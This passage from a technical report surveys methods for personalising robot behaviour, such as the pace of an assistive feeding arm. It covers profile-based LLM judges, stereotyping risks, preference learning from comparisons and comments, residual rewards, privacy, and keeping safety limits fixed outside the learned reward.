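The participants also tried a chatbot whose prompt included information about them. They chose its first response 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without that information. Its responses were shorter, which explains much of the difference. The models were small ones from the Llama family (2024). The result shows that adding a profile can change something else, such as length, that matters more to people than personalization, but it doesn't show that profiles generally do harm.

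### Agreement with whom?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model judging personalised answers agreed with human ratings in 97.5% of 2,830 cases. This doesn't overturn the more pessimistic findings, because the model's instructions already included what people wanted, so it didn't have to infer it.

Each case starts with a question that a real user asked online and a rubric listing what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B (2024), was given the rubric and scored both. The ratings it matched came from annotators using the same rubric, not from the users who had asked the questions. In this report's terms, the rubric is a stated wish. The robot equivalent would be to tell a teacher that the diner wants the spoon to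 move slowly, show it one slow attempt and one fast one, and compare its label with that of a stranger who was told the same thing.

With the rubric, Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended response in 97.8% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the subject. Without the rubric or a profile, the best score on any subject was 75.94%, also by Gemini 3 Flash. The model knew nothing about the user in that case, and Ma and colleagues attribute its score to an overlap between what one person asks for and what most people find helpful. The responses that avoided the rubric were also somewhat less helpful in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

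The benchmark also tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from past questions, with less impressive results. Adding those questions to the prompts of standard reward models lowered their accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict a rubric from the history, and gave the reward models that rubric instead. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached with no profile. The result suggests a sensible design for a robot, in which one program writes down a guess such as "probably wants the spoon to pause before her lips" and the VLM teacher applies it. The diner or a carer could read the guess and correct it.

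Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) argue in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* that the problem is artificial profiles. They used a language model to summarise people's posts on the social network Bluesky as short biographies, then created training data for other models from those biographies. Their automated judge, GPT-OSS-120B (2025), agreed with human readers on 90.14% of comparisons between two personalised responses.

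The human readers were nine computer science graduate students, who saw the same profile as the judge and picked the response that seemed more personalised and useful. Nobody asked the person whose profile it was, so the judge and the readers could agree and both be wrong about that person. In Dong and colleagues' survey test, human readers of a profile were right about the person 63% of the time. If a judge agreed with such readers 90% of the time, and its disagreements were unrelated to their mistakes, it would be right about the person only 60% of the time (0.90 × 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.37). This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tasks.

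Li and colleagues also used the PRISM ratings, which record real people's choices. On these, models trained with the Bluesky profiles did no better overall than models trained with invented ones. The teacher model had given the same preference label with either type of profile in 87.2% of the training pairs. Li and colleagues say this is because PRISM required them to convert rich biographies into categories such as age and birthplace.

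Recommending films, books and news went better, and training on the Bluesky profiles beat training on the invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. The Bluesky profiles raised the F1 score of a small model, Gemma 3 4B (2025), from 0.309 to 0.643 for predicting which books people liked, while the invented profiles raised it to 0.510. With music, training on either kind of profile lowered the scores. The results are good evidence that realistic profiles make better training material. But when predicting what someone would like, the models received that person's own history of likes and dislikes, which is much closer to the preference in question than a general biography.

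### When the profile turns into a stereotype

A teacher with little information about a user may guess from what it associates with the user's group. Li and colleagues warn that profiles built from age, gender or nationality often rely on stereotypes, and Dong and colleagues expect the social biases of language models to appear in personalised judging too. Neither study measured how often this happens. It would be easy to miss, because a correct generalisation about a group raises average accuracy.

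Suppose a feeding arm serves 100 older and 100 younger diners. Of these, 80 older and 40 younger diners want a slow spoon, and the rest want a fast one. A teacher that ignores age does best by choosing "slow" for everyone, which suits 120 diners. A teacher that chooses "slow" for the older group and "fast" for the younger group suits 140. The net gain of 20 comes entirely from the younger group. The 20 older diners who want a fast spoon are no better off, although the teacher now has a profile for each of them.

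If the generalisation is wrong, using the profile is worse than ignoring it. Suppose that only 45 of the older diners want a slow spoon. Choosing "fast" for everyone would then suit 115 people, while choosing "slow" for all the older diners and "fast" for the rest would suit 105.

The error can also persist. A policy trained to move slowly produces only slow attempts, so the diner never sees a faster one she might have preferred. Someone who has trouble speaking is more likely to need a profile and less able to correct it.

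Models may also use details irrelevant to the question. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model framed an answer about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*. Another treated the release years of a few films as a sign of taste. A feeding robot's teacher could make a similar mistake by predicting that a retired dancer would prefer a flamboyant path.

Participants in PRISM-X rated several ways of personalising an AI system on usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. Methods that rely on what people state or rate averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer their wishes from other data averaged 52.5. Inference from psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. These participants were thinking about chatbots, though, and someone who finds it exhausting to give instructions might feel differently about a feeding arm that infers their wishes.

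The swapping test can help detect stereotyping if the researcher swaps profiles within a group. Swapping the profiles of an 82-year-old and a 25-year-old shows only whether the teacher uses some difference between them, which may be only age. A stricter test swaps the profiles of two 82-year-olds with similar health but different preferences. If the teacher's labels suit each person equally well with either profile, the teacher is probably relying on little besides their age and health.

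## What can the robot learn from the person's own feedback?

A diner may be unable to describe the pace she wants, and her profile may not reveal it, but she can usually say which of two attempts she liked better. Her answer is direct evidence of what she wants. But each comparison takes her time, and a robot needs thousands of them to learn a whole task from one person. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a person's answers only to learn that person's particular preferences.

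### A shared reward and a personal term

One way is to split the reward for user $u$ into two parts:

$$r_u(\sigma) = r_{\text{task}}(\sigma) + w_u \cdot \varphi(\sigma)$$

The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is the same for everyone. It measures whether the food reached the mouth without spilling, and a generic teacher could supply it. The features $\varphi$ are measurements of the attempt, such as the spoon's average speed and its distance from the face. The weights $w_u$ are numbers specific to this user, one for each feature. The dot means the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

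If speed in centimetres per second is the only feature and the diner's weight on it is −0.22, an attempt at 10 cm per second scores 2.2 points more than one at 20. If the slow attempt spills a drop of soup and the task reward deducts 1 point, it still leads by 1.2 points. If it misses her mouth and loses 10 points, the fast attempt scores higher. The weight therefore determines how much task performance the robot gives up to move the spoon more slowly.

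The program can learn the weights with the same Bradley–Terry model as before. After each choice, it changes them by

$$\Delta w_u = \eta\,(1-P)\,\bigl(\varphi(\text{chosen}) - \varphi(\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the current reward gave to the choice she made, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. If she picks the slower attempt, the weight on speed falls. If she picks a clean attempt over one that spilled, the task reward already predicted her choice, so $P$ is near 1 and her personal weights barely move. Her answers therefore affect the weights most when the task reward can't explain them.

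### What three choices reveal

The program can also track the uncertainty in its estimates. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the diner wanting a slow spoon, being indifferent, or wanting a fast one, with weights of −0.22, 0 and 0.22. It shows her two equally clean attempts that differ in speed by 10 cm per second. The three types of diner would choose the slower attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

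After each choice, the program applies Bayes' theorem and multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would choose that way. It then rescales the results to total 100%.

| Choices so far | Wants slow | Indifferent | Wants fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Slow | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Slow, slow | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Slow, slow, slow | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the products are 0.729, 0.125 and 0.001, and 0.729 is 85% of their total.

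The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. If the diner is tired and repeats her first answer, the three choices provide only as much evidence as one, and the program's confidence should be 60%. If she always picks the video on the left, her choices provide no evidence of what she prefers.

How much the robot learns also depends on which pair of attempts it shows. If the two attempts differ by only 2 cm per second, a diner who wants a slow spoon picks the slower one 61% of the time. Her answer then gives about 0.02 bits of information about her type, compared with 0.35 bits for the wider gap. A program can use this calculation to pick the most informative pair to show next, which is called active learning.

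### When the right feature is missing

All of this works only if $\varphi$ includes what the diner cares about. Suppose she wants the spoon to follow a curved path, but the program measures only speed. She picks the curved path in ten comparisons. If half of the curved attempts happened to be slow, the program records five choices of "slow" and five of "fast" and assigns a 99% probability to her being indifferent to speed. That may well be correct, but the program has no weight for curvature, so her answers can't make the robot follow a curved path.

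If every curved attempt was also the slower one, the program assigns a probability of more than 99% to her wanting a slow spoon, and the robot moves slowly towards her in a straight line. More comparisons of the same kind would only raise that probability.

Listing every feature that anyone might care about would give the robot more weights to learn, and each new weight takes more answers. *SIRL* (2023) proposes learning the features from people instead, by asking them which robot behaviours are similar rather than which they prefer. A network learns features that reproduce those judgments. The robot can then reuse the features for each new user and learn only that user's preferences. A manufacturer could collect the similarity judgments once, from people other than the eventual owner.

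Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, use one user's own preferences to shape the features. Their method, RAPL, starts with a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, which converts each video frame into a list of numbers. The user ranks sets of three videos. For videos $i$, $j$ and $k$, from best to worst, the method models the probability of that ranking as

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

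where $d$ is the distance between two videos, which is the lowest total cost of matching the frames of one with the frames of the other. If $d(i,j)$ is 1 and $d(i,k)$ is 3, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network's last layer to make the user's rankings more probable, so videos that she likes end up close together. The robot then earns more reward the better its frames match those of preferred demonstrations.

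In one simulated task, the user wanted a robot arm to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL produced a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a policy trained on the user's exact reward. A reward model trained directly on the same rankings reached only about 10%, and its network focused on irrelevant parts of the image. With 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%.

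In a simpler pushing game, Tian and colleagues also tried a reward that measures only visual progress towards the goal. As one would expect, it gave high scores to attempts that made progress but violated the user's preference.

The results are promising for preferences about where objects go and how they are grouped, but the "user" was a formula that ranked videos by a known reward. RAPL also needed ten demonstrations of the preferred behaviour, and its policies received the exact positions of objects. The distance measure also compares the pictures in two videos without regard to their order. Two videos of the same path, one at half the speed of the other, contain nearly the same pictures in the same proportions, so the method would have difficulty learning a preference about pace.

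### Using other people's answers

A new user's answers go further if the robot already knows how people tend to differ. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train on comparisons from many users and record which ones came from the same person. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's answers and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes the user. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

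$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\log P(y \mid \sigma^0, \sigma^1, z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid \text{answers}) \,\|\, p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term measures how well the reward model predicts the user's labels from $z$. The second penalizes moving the distribution $q$ away from $p$, which describes users in general. A description of the user therefore has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

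The policy also takes $z$ as an input, so the robot can adapt to a new user from their answers to some questions, without retraining. $z$ serves the same purpose as $w_u$, but the network learns which differences between people matter, and it can learn only those that appear in its training data. If everyone in the data liked straight paths, a few answers from a diner who likes curves would probably not be enough for the robot to adapt.

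In one simulated home, a robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places a simulated user preferred. The method usually found the right place, while a robot with one shared reward did not. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed.

Comparisons provide little information about how large a reward should be, so the learned rewards can be much larger for one user than for another, which disrupts the training of a policy for both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others, which is always between 0 and 1. This is the Borda count again, but calculated for one user, so it doesn't mix the preferences of people who disagree.

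Tests on text suggest how much a few answers can help. Poddar and colleagues simulated chatbot users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, and kept only the comparisons on which the two groups disagreed. With Llama 2 7B (2023), a shared reward model predicted 47% of choices, while a personalised one given two to eight answers from each user predicted 76%. With a smaller model, GPT-2 (2019), and four kinds of user, the personalised reward model was 61% accurate and the shared one 53%. Real people's tastes are probably harder to sort than those of simulated users.

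### Changing the manner without losing the task

Even if a reward captures the user's preferences correctly, training on it alone can make the robot worse at its task. For example, the robot may become gentle but stop delivering the food. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, address this by leaving a trained policy unchanged and adding a small network that modifies its actions.

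At each moment, the original policy proposes ten actions, ranked by how likely it was to take them. The added network alters each one slightly, and a reward model trained on the user's comparisons ranks the altered actions. Training penalises moving too far from the original actions, which could spoil the task, and disagreement between the two rankings, which means the robot's first choice isn't the user's.

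The researchers tested the method, PbARL, on simulated feeding, drinking and scratching an itch. Their simulated users had weights much like $w_u$. Compared with a neutral user, the cautious user gave 2 times the weight to the penalty for high speed and 2.5 times the weight to the penalty for strong force near the target. The impatient user gave both penalties half the neutral user's weight. A program answered 5,000 comparisons for each user and task. The table gives success rates for the cautious user.

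| Policy | Feeding | Drinking | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not personalised | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| Trained mostly from scratch on comparisons | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the user's reward | 69% | 61% | 56% |
| PbARL | 83% | 70% | 69% |

Training mostly from scratch did badly partly because it had a tenth of the comparisons used in that method's original study. The result shows that a person would have to give many answers just to teach the robot the task. PbARL also had the highest preference score in eight of the nine combinations of user and task. But that score came from the learned reward model used in training, so it doesn't show how well the robot did under the simulated user's actual weights.

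Eight people then tried PbARL on a real feeding arm. Each gave 200 preference labels, 10 after trying pairs of movements in person and 190 after watching videos. They rated PbARL significantly higher than both the original policy and ordinary fine-tuning on satisfaction and on how personal the behaviour felt.

Participants thought the fine-tuned robot was more personal than the original but no more satisfying. It might slow down for a cautious diner and then stop with the spoon too far from the mouth. This supports keeping the task separate from how the robot does it. However, eight people are a small sample, and 95% of their labels came from videos, which can't show how a spoon feels against the lips.

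### Comments that name the feature

A choice between two videos doesn't show why the person made it. If the diner says "slower than that", she names both the feature she cares about, speed, and the direction she wants it to change. Yang, Jun and colleagues built a method around such comments in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024).

The method first learns from pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how they differ, such as "move farther from the stove". It represents trajectories and sentences as points in the same space, so that adding the sentence to the first trajectory leads towards the second. When a user comments on an attempt, the program adds the comment to it and gets the position of an imaginary, improved attempt. It then trains the reward model in two ways:

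- The improved attempt should score higher than the one the user saw.
- It should also score higher than the attempts that other comments would have produced, because the user chose to mention this and not something else.

In simulation, the learned space gave the correct direction for 83% to 85% of new pairs and sentences, so the method would get roughly one comment in six wrong.

Ten people used the method with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comments and, separately, made 20 comparisons. Comments took 11.3% less time per query, even including typing, and scored 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions. Nine people found commenting time-efficient, but only one said the same of comparing. However, more people found comparing convenient (eight) than commenting (six).

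This study is weaker evidence about individual preferences than it seems, because participants were told to aim for a robot that picked up the spoon and avoided the pan. Only the speed was left to their own taste. A robot could therefore earn good ratings by learning the goals that all participants had been given.

*TacStyle* (June 2026) deals with contact and touch, and needs labels for only the two extremes of a style, such as "firm" and "gentle". The robot learns from demonstrations that include touch readings, such as wiping a table at five different pressures. A network summarises the style of each demonstration as a single number, and training makes the gap between two numbers proportional to the difference between the movements. GPT-4o mini (2024) receives the two labels, the current number and the user's request, then picks a new number that the policy uses to adjust the robot's movement.

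In simulated wiping and in folding a T-shirt with a real arm, *TacStyle* came closer to the target style than policies that took the words directly as input and had labels for the same two extremes. Those policies needed labels for every style in the data to do about as well. When asked several times in a row to fold "a bit more loosely than before", *TacStyle* loosened the fold step by step. The other policies ended up with similar folds whether asked for tighter or looser ones.

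The researchers defined "a bit" themselves, in a prompt that told the model to move 10% to 20% of the range for "slightly" and 30% to 40% for "much more". A user who means less than that will have to correct the robot back. A language model also generated the requests, and the method handles only one quality at a time, so it couldn't follow "firmly but slowly". The design is still useful for a feeding arm, because a diner could adjust the spoon's pressure in a few comments and the robot wouldn't have to judge force from images.

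### Could a generic teacher supply the starting point?

All of these methods need the task reward or a working policy from somewhere. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, begin with an imperfect reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'_\psi\bigl(s,a,r_0(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, and $r_0$ is the prior reward, which stays fixed. The correction $r'_\psi$ is a neural network that also takes the prior's score as input, and its output lies between −1 and 1.

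The prior can be a formula written by an engineer, code written by GPT-5 (2025), or a reward learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues found that adding a correction worked better than continuing to train the prior. On a button-pressing task, success stalled at 20% when they kept training a reward learned from demonstrations, but reached 100% when they added a correction to the same reward.

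With a good prior, the robot also needs fewer comparisons. With 500 comparisons instead of the usual 5,000, the success rate fell below 60% without a prior but stayed at 85% or more with the engineer's formulas or GPT-5's code. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the success rate for pressing the button was 99% with an engineer's prior, 91% with GPT-5's and 16% with none. With 15% wrong labels, these figures fell to 46%, 49% and 2%. When five volunteers supplied labels for opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons, the robot again learned faster with the prior.

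A generic VLM teacher could plausibly provide $r_0$. A company would train a reward model on the teacher's labels, freeze it, and learn a correction from each owner's comparisons. Cao and colleagues didn't test a VLM teacher in this role, and their labels taught the robot to complete tasks, not to suit a particular person. Their results are still somewhat encouraging, because the robot learned to press the button every time even when they reversed the prior so that it rewarded the opposite of progress. The correction had learned to treat a low score from the prior as a sign of progress.

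A teacher's bias is less uniform than a reversed score. The teacher might score spills correctly, misjudge this diner's pace and be inconsistent about paths, so the correction would have to learn when the teacher is reliable. The correction also stays between −1 and 1, so it can shift the difference between two moments by at most 2 points. If the prior scores the fast movement 3 points higher at every moment, no amount of feedback will make the robot prefer the slow one. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk by rescaling the prior.

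The correction couldn't learn about pace from still images alone either, but it can use different inputs from the prior. In the image-based version of Cao and colleagues' method, the prior can use the robot's own position while the correction uses images. For a feeding arm, the generic prior could use images while the personal correction uses the arm's speed and force.

### The cost in time and mistakes

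The amount of feedback varies widely between these methods, and so does the evidence that real people can provide it.

| Method | Feedback from each user | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 rankings of three videos, or 25 with lower success | Formula |
| Variational preference learning, on text | 2 to 8 comparisons | Simulated users |
| PbARL, on a real feeding arm | 200 comparisons | Eight people |
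| Comparative language feedback | 20 comments | Ten people |
| *TacStyle* | One comment per adjustment | GPT-4o mini |

People in Shankar and colleagues' study took about 44 seconds to compare each pair of robot settings. At that pace, 200 comparisons would take nearly two and a half hours, while 25 would take 18 minutes. An owner might accept several hours of work for an arm that will feed them every day for years. That much work would be unreasonable for a robot that visits once a week, and impossible for some people with severe fatigue.

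People also give inconsistent answers. If the diner in the earlier example chooses "slow" three times and then "fast" once, the probability that she wants a slow spoon drops from 85% to 53%. That may accurately reflect her uncertainty, or she may have slipped once. Some people also pick an answer when they notice no difference, as in Canal and colleagues' study. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties, which makes labelling quicker but produces random labels when volunteers can't tell the options apart. An "equal" button would avoid this.

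### When the diner changes her mind

A change of mind is harder to handle than a slip, because the program counts old answers as evidence against the new ones. Suppose the diner chose "slow" 20 times in her first month, then got used to the arm and now wants it to move fast. With the three types above, the program rates a slow spoon as her most likely preference until she has chosen "fast" eight times. It then rates her as most likely indifferent, and doesn't rate a fast spoon as most likely until she has chosen "fast" 55 times.

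Giving old answers less weight helps. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, 12 choices of "fast" are enough. But a program that forgets quickly may follow a passing mood, and it must relearn an old preference when it returns, as in the homes where a resident fell ill twice. Wang and colleagues leave preferences that change over time to future work on PbARL.

Asking the diner again at intervals may work better than waiting for her to complain, because a slow robot gives her no faster option to choose. The program could occasionally show her a video of a faster movement, so she could update her preference without experiencing a movement she might dislike.

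### Privacy

Feedback has one privacy advantage over a profile, since the robot doesn't need to know the user's age, diagnosis or personality. The videos users give feedback on needn't come from their homes either. In simulation, RAPL learned features from videos of one make of robot arm and used them to train another make successfully, so a company could show every owner the same recordings.

The learned weights are still personal information. If a diner's weight on force near her mouth rises steadily over several months, eating may have become painful for her. Free comments can reveal even more. Because shared and personal rewards are separate, a partial solution is to keep $w_u$ on the robot and send the manufacturer only data about the task. This is harder with variational preference learning, because training the encoder requires pooling many users' answers, grouped by person.

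### Wishes that conflict with safety

A personal term can also outweigh a shared standard. Suppose an impatient diner's personal term adds 0.22 points for each cm per second of speed, and the task reward deducts 5 points for any attempt faster than 30 cm per second. An attempt at 55 cm per second earns 5.5 more points for speed than one at 30, which is more than the deduction, so the robot learns to break the limit. A larger deduction wouldn't rule this out, since enough choices of "fast" could raise her weight until it outweighed that deduction too.

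It is safer to set fixed limits on speed and force than to include them in the reward sum. The robot then maximises $r_u$ only among movements that stay below those limits, and the arm's controller enforces them whatever the policy has learned. PbARL's penalty for departing from the original actions doesn't guarantee such limits, because it only discourages large changes.

Someone still has to set the limits. Strict limits can override reasonable wishes, such as those of a diner who has eaten quickly all her life and finds a cautious arm humiliating, but limits that are too loose fail a person who chokes easily and overestimates what she can manage. A therapist who has watched a diner eat could set her limits, and the robot would then use her feedback to choose the pace within them.
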